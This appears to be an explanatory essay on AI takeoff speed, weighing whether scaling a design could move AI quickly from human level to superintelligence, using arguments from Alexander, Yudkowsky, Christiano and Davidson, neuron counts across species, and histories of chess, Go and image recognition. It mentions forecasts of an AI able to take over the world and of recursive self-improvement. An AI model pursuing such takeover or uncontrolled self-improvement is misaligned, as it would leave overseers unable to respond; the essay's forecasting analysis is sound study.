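# Could AI Go Quickly from Human Level to Superintelligence by Scaling Up, and How Much Time Would That Leave to Respond?

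## The argument that a working design need only be made bigger

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work a person would need to think about. Human-level AI does nearly all intellectual work about as well as a capable person, and superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, and its speed is measured in calendar time. A faster takeoff would leave people less time to notice that something was going wrong and respond.

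One argument for a short takeoff is that the hard part of building a mind is finding a design that thinks at all. Once engineers have a machine that thinks as well as a dog, the argument goes, they have done most of the inventing, and they can reach human level, and then pass the best humans, by building a bigger version of the same design.

"Bigger" has a fairly exact meaning for present-day AI. A model is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and large models have billions of them. Training adjusts those numbers, example after example, until the outputs get better. Compute is the amount of arithmetic a computer does, and training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. Simple scaling means giving the same design more compute, parameters and data, with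 no new idea.

### Alexander's slow, moderate and fast scenarios

The blogger Scott Alexander gave a popular account of takeoff speeds in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), loosely adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Alexander imagines a scale a little like IQ, though he warns that real IQ does not work this way, with a rat at 10 and Einstein at 200. In his example, AI starts at rat level in 2020 and gains two points a year, which he calls a slow takeoff.

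Then he argues that he has rigged the scale. Evolution took about fifty million years, and major redesigns of several brain structures, to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimps. Getting from chimps to humans took only about five million years and very minor changes, and the gap between an average person and Einstein is ordinary variation within one species. He therefore redraws the scale with all humans close together near the top, keeps the rate of progress at two points a year, and gets what he calls a moderate takeoff.

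| Level | Slow: points | Slow: year | Moderate: points | Moderate: year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 2020 | 30 | 2020 |
| Chimp | 30 | 2035 | 60 | 2035 |
| "Village idiot" | 60 | 2050 | 90 | 2050 |
| Average human | 100 | 2070 | 98 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 200 | 2120 | 100 | 2055 |
| As far above Einstein as Einstein is above the village idiot | 340 | 2190 | 110 | 2060 |

(The slow dates after 2020 run five years later than two points a year would give, which makes no difference to the argument.)

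The two histories are identical until 2050, when AI reaches the village idiot's level, so someone watching that year could not tell from the dates alone which history they were living in. In the slow one, AI takes another twenty years to match an average person and fifty more to match Einstein. Alexander imagines people spending those fifty years working with AI as equals, testing and reprogramming it and building institutions, and in that case he sees little point in planning now. In the moderate history, AI takes four years to match an average person, one more to match Einstein, and five more to reach superintelligence. AI never speeds up in either history; the moderate one leaves less time only because it puts these levels closer together on the scale of intelligence.

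Alexander builds a second moderate timeline by adding fifty years to each date in the history of computer Go. In it, AI resembles a young child in 2047, still trails a smart adult in late 2065, and is far beyond Einstein in 2066.

In the fast scenario, AI crosses the whole human range in days or weeks. Alexander considers whether more powerful hardware could make this happen. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, ran at about 0.5 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). TaihuLight, then the world's fastest supercomputer, ran at almost 100 petaflops. If someone built a human-level AI on a machine like AlphaGo's and then moved it to one like TaihuLight, it would have about 200 times the computing power. Alexander doubts that its IQ would go from 100 to 20,000, but wonders whether it might reach 200 or 300. He concludes that this is "hard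 to say", and the example doesn't settle it.

Bostrom's own definitions of takeoff speed depend only on duration. In Katja Grace's summary, *Superintelligence 6* (2014), part of an online reading group on his book, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not rule out a slow one.

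### Why the human range might be narrow

Alexander's redrawn scale comes from *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The essay describes a diagram he used in lectures, a long horizontal line with a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. The last two almost touch, and a long stretch of the line to their right is empty. Yudkowsky puts them so close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he argues that they differ only by minor genetic tweaks. He adds that a chimp could not tell the two men apart.

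The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged far off to the right. Yudkowsky replied mostly that Hofstadter had failed to imagine anything much better than Einstein, such as a computer the size of Jupiter. He admits that his own examples come from science fiction and that generalising from fiction is a fallacy, so his reply doesn't answer Hofstadter's objection. I think the two men were measuring different things, since Einstein is close to the village idiot in brain design but very far from him in what he could discover. The takeoff argument depends on AI developers' effort moving AI along the line of designs at a roughly even pace, which anatomy alone cannot establish.

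The narrow range makes the dog-level argument plausible. Different writers start from different animals, and Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) starts from a cow. He proposes a zoological IQ based on how much evolutionary work each brain took. Modern humans score 100, *Homo erectus* 99.9, chimps 99, cows 90, and nematodes, which are tiny worms, 1. He points out that breeding the smartest people with one another for a few generations would produce very smart great-grandchildren without anyone inventing a new part of the brain. He concludes that the real design work ends at "a level way below humans". Above that level, the limits on intelligence are mostly physical trade-offs, such as the size of head that fits through a birth canal or the cancer risk from faster-growing neurons.

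Computers face neither trade-off. Alexander writes that AI researchers might therefore need only enough principles of intelligence to build an AI as smart as a cow. He suggests they could then reach human level by setting the number of simulated neurons to a hundred billion, and superintelligence by raising it to a trillion. In his example of a "hard takeoff", an AI is as smart as a cow on January 1, and by February 1 it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and begun building a ring around the sun.

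A more basic objection is that minds may not fit on a line. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) uses a graph to argue that if the vertical axis has no linear ordering of intelligence, then intelligence cannot be what grows exponentially. Alexander's recent description of AI tends to support this. In *My AI Opinions* (2026) he writes that AI is in a certain sense already smart enough for most knowledge work, since it can answer problems in quantum physics, yet it gets confused, makes things up and has little grasp of its own situation. Such a system does not fit at any single point between a rat and Einstein.

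The objection is weaker than it may look, because superintelligence means exceeding people in nearly every field, and a system could get there unevenly, one field after another. *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's case for alarm, predicts that weak AIs with an odd mix of subhuman and superhuman skills will be followed by strong AIs well outside the human range. But this unevenness does remove the clear warning in Alexander's scenarios, the year in which everyone can see that AI has reached the level of the village idiot.

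### The argument in four premises

Written out, the argument looks like this:

1. A single design can span the levels, from a simple animal's intelligence to superintelligence.
2. The distance from human level to superintelligence is small when counted in inputs, meaning compute, parameters and data.
3. Developers can add those inputs quickly.
4. People notice, decide and act more slowly than that.

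Some made-up numbers show how the premises combine. Suppose superintelligence takes ten times the training compute of human-level AI, and a developer can assemble the machines and finish the training in three months. Then the takeoff lasts three months, and a government that needs a year to act would be too late. If superintelligence instead takes ten thousand times the compute, and the developer needs fifteen years to gather it, the takeoff lasts fifteen years, and a government could follow and regulate it. The argument needs all four premises, and each is a factual claim that could be false.

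Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are the best real example of one design improving greatly as it was made bigger. The introductory text *AI Safety 101* says that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with roughly the methods it had used for GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that the only significant difference was the size of the model and the amount of data. GPT-1 could barely count to ten in 2018, while GPT-4 could write complex programs. All of this progress happened below human-level AI, so it leaves open whether the same design would keep improving past that level. Comparisons between the brains of different species also bear on this question, as do experiments in which researchers enlarge a model and change nothing else.

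Some people who expect superintelligence to be catastrophic do not rely on a single design. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares allow, in *But aren’t there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, that AI may still need new architectural insights like the ones behind earlier advances. I worry most about the version of the argument that requires one such insight and almost nothing else. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes predicts that some design other than today's language models will go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, a belief he admits is unusual. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, allots millions of person-years to the same gap. If Byrnes is right, watching today's models would give people very little warning.

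*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* takes the opposite view, calling it "grossly implausible" that one key insight could unlock superhuman intelligence, given how complex human intelligence is and how slowly but steadily AI research had advanced over sixty years. I find the point about complexity stronger than the one about history. The GPT models were part of that steady advance, and if *AI Safety 101* is right, most of the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from making the models bigger.

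The popular versions of the argument give the least support to their premise about how far apart human level and superintelligence are in inputs. Alexander's extra zero on the neuron count and his computer with two hundred times the power are both illustrations. AISafety.info, a website of introductions to AI safety, compares the human range of intelligence to the human range of sizes, a small window in a universe of very large and very small things, but only as a "maybe". Measurements would have to come from brains, from how long machines took to go from ordinary to champion performance at games and other tasks, and from experiments on how much a model gains with each tenfold increase in compute.

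Bostrom observed that a project might quickly grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. *The Problem* makes the same point in current terms, noting that a developer can sometimes get ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. The quickest case is a hardware overhang, which is existing computing power that a developer could immediately apply to a newly found design. Alexander's supercomputer is an example.

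Grace raised what seems to me the best objection to the overhang argument. She asked why developers would not already be using a lot of hardware before they reached human level, if it is cheap, useful and able to stand in for clever software. She made the same objection to Bostrom's suggestion that a new human-level AI might leap ahead by reading the whole internet, since the AI would probably have read most of it while learning to read. Another member of the group replied that weaker systems might be unable to use such resources at all, so the ability to use them would arrive in a jump, but conceded that someone would have to explain the jump.

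Her objection is a serious problem for Alexander's story. A company close to human-level AI would probably already be running it on the biggest cluster it could get, and would have no idle machine two hundred times larger to move it to. Further growth would then have to wait for new chips, buildings and power stations, so the key evidence would be how fast these can be built. The objection is much weaker against Byrnes. Hardly anyone would have devoted hardware to a design that looked irrelevant, and when it began to work, the data centres that companies had built for language models would already be available.

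Reaction time is the time between a recognisable warning and the last moment at which acting would still change the result. Response time is the time a company or government needs to notice, decide and act. The argument concludes that reaction time will be shorter than response time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to force decisions much faster than human institutions can handle through their usual deliberation and slow trial and error. Records of how long companies, legislatures and regulators took to respond to past dangers can be used to test this.

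Late warnings leave even less time to respond. Alexander imagines a hundred colonists on Mars, which can feed ten billion people. Their population doubles every twenty years, and they agree to worry about overpopulation only when Mars is three quarters full. They reach that point after more than five centuries, and then have about eight years before Mars is full (Alexander's own figure is six).

### Bigger systems, more copies and self-improvement

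Alexander's case for a fast takeoff conflates three ways of getting from human level to superintelligence, as do many later versions of the argument. A developer can build a bigger system, which is the only one of the three that is simple scaling. A developer can also run the existing system faster or in more copies. Or AI can do the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research, a process called recursive self-improvement.

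The supercomputer example shows how easily running a system faster can be confused with making it bigger. Moving a trained model to a faster machine doesn't change its parameters. The model gives the same answers sooner, or more of them at once, and it may do somewhat better if it can use the extra power to reason for longer. To get a bigger system, the developer has to train a new model, and training a large one takes weeks or months. That alone makes it hard to believe that present-day AI could take off in days through simple scaling.

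Alexander partly recognises this. Even if the faster computer made the AI no smarter, he notes, the AI would think two hundred times faster, and an Einstein who used to make one great discovery every five years would make one about every nine days. Speed and numbers are both advantages. Bostrom, as Grace summarises him in *Superintelligence 5*, says that computer components run about ten million times faster than neurons and that people can duplicate software as often as they like. But making a thousand copies of an average researcher doesn't make any of them a better researcher. The copies help most with work that divides into parts, and perhaps not at all with a problem that none of them can understand.

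Copies could still change the world quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers, we should expect about a century of technological progress in a decade, even if computing power stops growing, better methods arrive more slowly and no self-improvement loop starts. Someone could therefore reject all of the dog-level argument and still expect governments to struggle to keep up.

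Recursive self-improvement is close to the opposite of simple scaling, because the design itself keeps changing. Alexander imagines an AI that starts out making forty breakthroughs a year, each of which speeds it up by about 10%. If it starts on January 1, it is making a breakthrough every second by the end of March. This result assumes that each breakthrough is as easy to find as the last, and economists and AI researchers have written growth equations to explore what happens when that assumption fails.

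Fast-takeoff arguments have since moved towards AI's contribution to its own progress. AISafety.info lists several reasons to expect a short step from human level to superintelligence and introduces this one with "most importantly". Alexander, who once proposed adding a zero to the neuron count, now has an argument for speed that doesn't require it. *My takeaways from AI 2027* (Alexander, 2025) describes a takeoff of perhaps a single year, driven by compounding improvements in software and independent of limits on compute.

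In practice the routes reinforce one another, because a bigger system makes a better AI researcher, and a company with such a researcher will run many copies of it. But the evidence for each route is different. Enlarging a model while keeping its design fixed tests simple scaling and provides little evidence about self-improvement. Nor does a demonstration that AI speeds up AI research show that a dog-level design only needs to be made bigger.

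### Gradual progress can still be fast

A lot of confusion about takeoff comes from people taking "gradual" to mean "slow". Progress is continuous if AI passes through every level, but its speed depends on how long each level lasts. Alexander's moderate scenario is continuous, at a steady two points a year, yet it takes AI from the level of an average person to Einstein's in one year. The distinction between continuous and slow progress was central to a long debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

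In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Alexander discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson and agrees with him that "slow takeoff", a term Alexander had himself used for this kind of model, is misleading. He compares AI progress to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope can be continuous and the descent still terrifyingly fast. Davidson's model gives about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

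By Bostrom's definitions that is a moderate takeoff. Unlike the days-or-weeks scenario, it would give people several years to study increasingly capable systems, and they could find a safety problem in one system and fix it in the next. Whether the fix came in time would depend on how early someone with the power to act recognized the warning.

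## Comparisons of animal and human brains

Brains are the only systems known to produce minds ranging from a dog's level to a person's. Comparing them directly tests the argument's first premise, that one design can span these levels. Extrapolating from them bears on the second, that superintelligence takes only slightly more inputs than human-level intelligence. A brain is a network of neurons, cells that signal to one another across junctions called synapses. Its folded outer layer, the cerebral cortex, handles much of perception, planning and language. The cerebellum, at the back, helps control fine movement and contributes to thinking.

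### The human brain as a scaled-up primate brain

Nobody had directly counted the neurons in a whole human brain until 2009. Textbooks gave a figure of 100 billion, but the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, reports that none of the senior colleagues she asked could cite an original source. Her laboratory's method, which she described to Luke Muehlhauser (2014) in *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*, turns the brain into soup. Technicians dissolve the tissue in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei intact. Each brain cell has exactly one nucleus, so the number of nuclei gives the number of cells. The technicians stain the nuclei, shake the soup until it is even, count the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope and scale up to the whole brain. A second stain identifies the neurons' nuclei.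 Counting a human brain this way takes about a month. The older method, stereology, estimates the total from counts in thin slices. It preserves the brain's layout, but its estimate can be wrong if the samples don't reflect how unevenly the cells are distributed.

Brains of the same weight can hold very different numbers of neurons. In rodents, neurons get larger as they become more numerous, so a brain with ten times the neurons weighs 35 times as much. Primate neurons stay about the same size, so a brain with ten times the neurons weighs only 11 times as much. The capuchin monkey therefore has about four times as many cortical neurons as the capybara, a giant rodent, even though its brain weighs 52 grams and the capybara's weighs 75. The monkey also behaves far more inventively. In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel similarly compares the brains of a cow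 and a chimp, which both weigh about 400 grams.

She then used the primate rule to predict that a brain of human weight, about 1.5 kilograms, would have 93 billion neurons. Her group's average for humans is 86 billion, so she calls the human brain a linearly scaled-up primate brain. The match is looser in the cortex, where humans have 16 billion neurons and the rule predicts 25 billion. An unusually large number of cortical neurons for a primate brain of that size therefore can't explain human intelligence. Humans also don't have a larger share of their cortical neurons in the prefrontal region, which is important for planning. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) puts that share at about 8% in both humans and other primates.

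The number of neurons in the human brain is disputed. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) argues that the evidence supports only a range of 61 to 99 billion, while *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025) defends the usual figure. Even 99 billion would be only slightly more than the primate rule predicts.

### Dogs, elephants and whales

*Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (Jardim-Messeder, Lambert et al., 2017) reports 429 million cortical neurons in a small mixed-breed dog and 627 million in a golden retriever. The average of the two, 528 million, is about a thirtieth of the human number. It is also about twice the number in a brown bear, whose cortex weighs more than three times as much as a dog's. *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere* (Collins, Turner et al., 2016) reports 3.7 billion neurons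 in one half of one chimpanzee's neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. Doubling that gives about 7.4 billion.

Elephants are hard to fit into any simple rule based on size. Herculano-Houzel had predicted that an elephant's brain, though three times as heavy as ours, would have fewer neurons. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found 257 billion neurons in one elephant's brain, three times the human total. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, perhaps because the trunk needs such fine control, and the cortex had only 5.6 billion. Herculano-Houzel then narrowed her claim from neurons in the whole brain to neurons in the cortex. Because she revised the claim to fit the elephant data, it deserves some suspicion until it has passed a new test.

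Stereology put the number of cortical neurons in a minke whale at 12.8 billion, and *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* reports that the pilot whale, a species of dolphin, has twice as many as humans. If the pilot whale count is right, the number of cortical neurons doesn't explain human intelligence. Herculano-Houzel's group predicted that even the largest whales would have no more than a few billion. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) counted cell nuclei in dissolved brain tissue from one minke whale and found 3.2 billion cortical neurons, a quarter of the older figure. This supports the prediction, though the result comes from the group that made it. It is still unclear whether minke whales are only about as clever as baboons, as the new count would suggest.

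| Animal | Brain weight | Cortical neurons | Human number divided by this | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown bear | 315 g | 0.25 billion | 65 | Jardim-Messeder and colleagues |
| Dog | 86 g | 0.53 billion | 31 | Jardim-Messeder and colleagues |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion | 5.1 | Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 5.6 billion | 2.9 | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues |
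| Chimp | about 400 g | 7.4 billion | 2.2 | Collins and colleagues |
| Human | 1,508 g | 16.3 billion | 1 | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues |

This is a problem for the dog-level argument, because dogs don't follow the primate rule. In dogs, as in most other mammals, the weight of the cortex rises roughly as the number of its neurons to the power 1.59. A dog with as many cortical neurons as a human would have 31 times as many as it has now, and its cortex would be about 230 times as heavy. That is some 15 kilograms, more than ten times the weight of a human cortex. Human brains depend on the more compact way that primates add neurons. This doesn't prove that a dog-like AI would need a redesign, because a computer doesn't have to fit inside a skull, but the only known route to human intelligence combined a more compact way of adding neurons with a large increase in their number.

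### The argument from chimps to humans

The rule of growth stayed the same between chimps and humans, and this comparison seems to support the argument much better. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander recounts a version that Yudkowsky put to Christiano, in which the step from rhesus monkey to chimp and the step from chimp to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first step produced a somewhat cleverer ape, while the second led to language, mathematics, nuclear bombs and spaceships. By this reasoning, AI developers could enlarge their models many times with unremarkable results, then enlarge them once more and get an AI that can take over the world.

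Herculano-Houzel had noticed much the same pattern in other species. By her rule, a gorilla has about three times as many neurons as a baboon, and a human has about three times as many as a gorilla. She suggests that ability may rise exponentially with the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, and that adding neurons may make a sudden difference beyond some threshold. These suggestions are conjecture, and she admits that the differences in ability are hard to quantify.

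The change also took only about seven million of the roughly 500 million years since the Cambrian period. Alexander notes that the same fraction of AI's history, which began in the mid-1950s, is about one year. He calls the comparison forced, and it is, because the pace of AI research doesn't depend on the pace of evolution. The genetic changes may have been modest too. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the human brain's size mainly to the fast growth of the foetal brain continuing into infancy, because of changes in how a few regulator genes operate.

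The fossils show that brain size rose in steps over millions of years, though, not in a single leap. Herculano-Houzel's estimates in *In the Light of Evolution*, based on the capacity of fossil skulls, start at 27 to 35 billion neurons for *Australopithecus* and its relatives. Early members of our own genus had 50 to 60 billion, *Homo erectus* 62 billion, and Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* 76 to 90 billion, which is within the modern range. Nearly all of the growth in human power came at the end of this period.

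**Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimps for scientific ability.** It favored chimps that were good at surviving as chimps, so simple improvements in technology or reasoning could easily have gone unmade for millions of years. Once selection began to favor those abilities, progress was fast because the easy improvements were still available. Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department, then opens one and sells millions of units overnight. AI developers, by contrast, try to make each system useful, so if a trivial change would make a product ten times better, they will probably have made it already.

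Yudkowsky answered that evolution didn't select humans for science either. It selected them for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brain proved general enough to build a nuclear plant. He granted that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers aim at generality directly. Alexander was persuaded that the chimp analogy should carry little weight. Christiano's reply seems stronger for today's large models, which companies test constantly. It applies less to an ability that nobody thinks to test, or to a neglected design of the kind Byrnes worries about.

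**Culture and language may explain much of the gap in power between chimps and humans.** Neanderthals had about as many neurons as we do but had no mathematics. Our species lived without writing for most of its existence, then went from the first farms to nuclear reactors with essentially the same brain. Yudkowsky accepts part of this, attributing the later gains to "added cognitive tech that didn't require new brainware". So the gap in power overstates the difference between one chimp's brain and one person's, because it includes what billions of people have learned and passed on.

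Language models already learn from that written record, so we shouldn't expect a larger model to repeat the whole human gain. Someone who expects a fast takeoff can reply that culture only began to accumulate quickly once brains were good enough, and that AI may still face a similar threshold. Chimps and macaques also pass on some learned skills, so the difference between them and humans looks more like one of degree, though it can still compound.

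**Evolution changed the brain's organisation as well as its size.** The anthropologist Ralph Holloway thinks reorganisation was at least as important as growth, according to *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution*. *The evolution of neuron types and cortical histology in apes and humans* (2007) describes differences between species in areas ranging from the visual cortex to the prefrontal cortex, and concludes that evolution modified many functional systems. In a statistical study by Smaers and Soligo, which Muehlhauser cited in a question to Herculano-Houzel, the pattern most closely tied to brain size accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in primate brain structure.

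She saw no conflict, because her rule relates the number of neurons in a brain region to that region's weight, and still allows regions to grow at different rates. Her work also shows that wiring changes with size. In larger primate cortices, a smaller fraction of neurons send long fibres to distant areas, so tripling the number of neurons multiplies the long-range ones by only about two and a half. The term "scaled-up" therefore fits the cell counts, but we can't conclude from them that evolution kept the design fixed.

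### Brain size among people

Human brains all have nearly the same design, so comparing them should isolate the effect of size. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson associates a 10% bigger brain with about 5 extra IQ points. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so if brain size has a standard deviation of about 10%, it accounts for only about a ninth of the variance in scores.

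Davidson extends the same relationship to a brain three times as big. Tripling takes between eleven and twelve successive 10% increases, which add about 60 IQ points. Roughly one person in thirty thousand scores that far above average, which is extraordinary but well short of superintelligence. Yet the same threefold difference in brain size separates humans from chimps. The two methods give such different answers that neither is a safe guide to what happens above human level.

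Even the 5 points may be partly due to causes other than brain size. Herculano-Houzel warns against applying rules about species to individuals, and cites a study by Schoenemann and colleagues that found no significant correlation between brain size and general ability within families. A larger brain may not even contain more neurons. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* found that, among 19 mice of the same age, those with bigger brains had no more neurons than the others. If the same is true of people, we can learn very little about the effect of adding neurons from the correlation between brain size and test scores. Davidson points out that machines may gain more from size than people do, because developers train bigger models on more data, while a child with a bigger brain doesn't get a longer childhood to learn in.

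### Turning brain ratios into compute

A model's parameters resemble synapses more than neurons, since many of them set how strongly one part of the network affects another. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data, because the computer does a few operations for each parameter on each piece of data. Davidson assumes that developers increase data in step with parameters, a recipe known as Chinchilla scaling after one of Google DeepMind's language models. If parameters go up by a factor *r*, data do too, and

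compute ratio = *r* × *r* = *r*²

Davidson assumes humans have about three times as many synapses as chimps, so *r* is 3 and the compute ratio is 9, which he rounds to 10. Humans have about 30 times as many cortical neurons as dogs, which gives a compute ratio of about 900.

The first assumption is that these are the right things to count. Counting cortical neurons gives a ratio of only 2.2 between humans and chimps, which implies five times the compute, while Yudkowsky's fourfold figure implies sixteen times. *In the Light of Evolution* cites a few measurements suggesting that synapse density is about the same across species. If so, the number of synapses rises in proportion to brain weight. A human brain weighs 17 times as much as a dog's, so the compute ratio between humans and dogs would fall from 900 to about 300.

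Counting synapses this way gives an elephant three times as many as a person. So synapses, the feature of brains most like a model's parameters, are a poor guide to intelligence. Cortical neurons are a better guide, but they have no exact counterpart in a language model, and the number in a human brain is uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* describes three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion cortical neurons. The lowest and highest of these give dog-to-human compute ratios of about 370 and 1,600.

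Data may not rise in proportion to parameters either. Davidson estimates that humans spend only one to two times as long learning as chimps do. If a model's data rose by that much while its parameters tripled, compute would rise only three to six times. He infers that tripling both parameters and data might improve a model by more than the difference between a chimp and a human. But if advanced skills need far more practice, data might have to rise faster than parameters. If data had to rise with the square of parameters, the thirtyfold increase in parameters from dog to human would take 27,000 times the compute.

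The calculation also assumes that the design stays the same and keeps becoming more capable as it grows. If humans are more intelligent than dogs partly because their brains are wired differently, making a dog-like AI thirty times larger would leave it below human level, and perhaps no increase in size would be enough. Developers could then improve the design as they enlarged the AI, but that would no longer be simple scaling. Scaling experiments are needed to test whether today's models keep improving with size.

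### From brains to machines

One piece of biological evidence suggests that intelligence can go well past the human level. Neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day per billion, and a human brain uses roughly 500 kilocalories a day. Herculano-Houzel argues in *In the Light of Evolution* that a great ape on a raw diet could hardly find enough hours to feed such a brain, and that our ancestors may have managed it only because they learned to cook. If food was what limited brain growth, human intelligence is roughly the most that a cooked diet could support. That limit would not apply to a data centre with a large power supply.

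Large brains evolved several times among mammals, including in whales and elephants, but only the human lineage went on to build reactors and computers. This suggests that a larger brain brings its full benefits only with the right design and the right circumstances, such as having hands and speech. Our ancestors' leap in ability is also only weak evidence that such leaps are common, because only a species that had made one could ask how easy it was.

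Davidson concedes that his use of chimps assumes minds can be ranked on a single scale, and *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* denies that large-brained primates are uniformly "more intelligent" than other mammals. AI's skills are even more uneven, so it could do many jobs long before it could do all of them. In Davidson's model, AI takes three years to go from being able to do a fifth of the work to being able to do all of it. His best guess is that this step requires about 10,000 times as much effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more arithmetic. That is a thousand times what his chimp comparison implies.

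There are no brains above human level to measure. If superintelligence is one more chimp-to-human step away, it would take about ten times the training compute of human-level AI. If it is as far above us as we are above dogs, it would take about nine hundred times, or almost three tenfold increases, and the time needed for each depends on how fast companies can add chips and power. The comparison among people suggests that ten times would be too little, since it implies that someone with a brain three times larger would still be within the human range.

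## The historical record of machines passing human performance

Machines have already overtaken the best people at several tasks, and for some of these we know when it happened. If the human range is as narrow as Yudkowsky's diagram implies, a program that plays like a weak amateur should beat the world champion soon afterwards. In most games that took decades, but progress in mathematics has been much faster.

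### Games and image recognition

Chess has the best record, because players share a rating scale called Elo. A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should score about ten points for each one the opponent scores. Beginners rate about 800, and the human record is 2,882, set by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, dates the first beginner-level program to 1957. It took another 49 years for a program to pass the human record, when Rybka reached 2,902 in 2006. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. The 1957 date is uncertain because it comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source.

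Programs gained 2,102 points over those 49 years, or about 43 a year. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3,558, an average gain of 47 points a year since 2006. The early and late ratings come from different sources, but programs seem to have improved at about the same pace before and after they passed the champions. This resembles Alexander's slow scenario, in which progress is steady and the human range is wide.

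AI took about 38 years to cross the range of human skill in draughts, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). In 1956 Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television a program that could beat novices. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, and took the title when he withdrew because of pancreatic cancer. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team worked out how to guarantee at least a draw from the opening position, so there was little room to play better than the best human.

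Go programs were already better than beginners by 1987, according to Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) estimates that AI took about 21 years to reach even a high professional level in that video game.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between |
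|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | about 2019 | about 21 |
| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Image recognition is the exception. In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. Five untrained people who tried the task for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) had a median score of 81%. A neural network called AlexNet beat that in 2012. In 2015 another network got 4.5% of the images wrong, slightly better than the 5.1% of a person who had practised. But hardly anyone competes seriously at labelling photographs, so the "top human" here is only the better of two trained volunteers. Even so, according to AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024), people still outperformed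 the models in real applications nine years after the 2015 result.

*The Problem* claims that AI vastly outperforms every human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that this is false for chess, Go, mathematics, essay writing and programming. One of the essay's defenders agreed that the sentence was hyperbolic, and suggested instead that people fall behind within a handful of years once AI can compete with professionals. That fits Go well but not chess, where professionals rate about 2,200 and programs, improving at their average pace, needed some 16 years to get from there to the top.

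### Alexander's second look at Go

Alexander had used Go as evidence that the human range is narrow. In 1997 the best program beat an 11-year-old only with the help of an 11-stone handicap, and as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. Six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Alexander (2017) compared this with Grace's data and found her case very convincing. Go programs had improved fairly gradually before AlphaGo, and in many fields computers had taken decades to get from mediocre to brilliant.

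He then looked for a way to keep both the data and Yudkowsky's intuition. Grace suggested that people differ largely because of harmful mutations. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design, or that adding a random part would improve it. We can therefore learn little from ordinary variation among people about how hard it is to build something smarter. Alexander accepted this argument, but it didn't explain why the gap between an average person and Einstein looks so large compared with the gap between a mouse and an average person.

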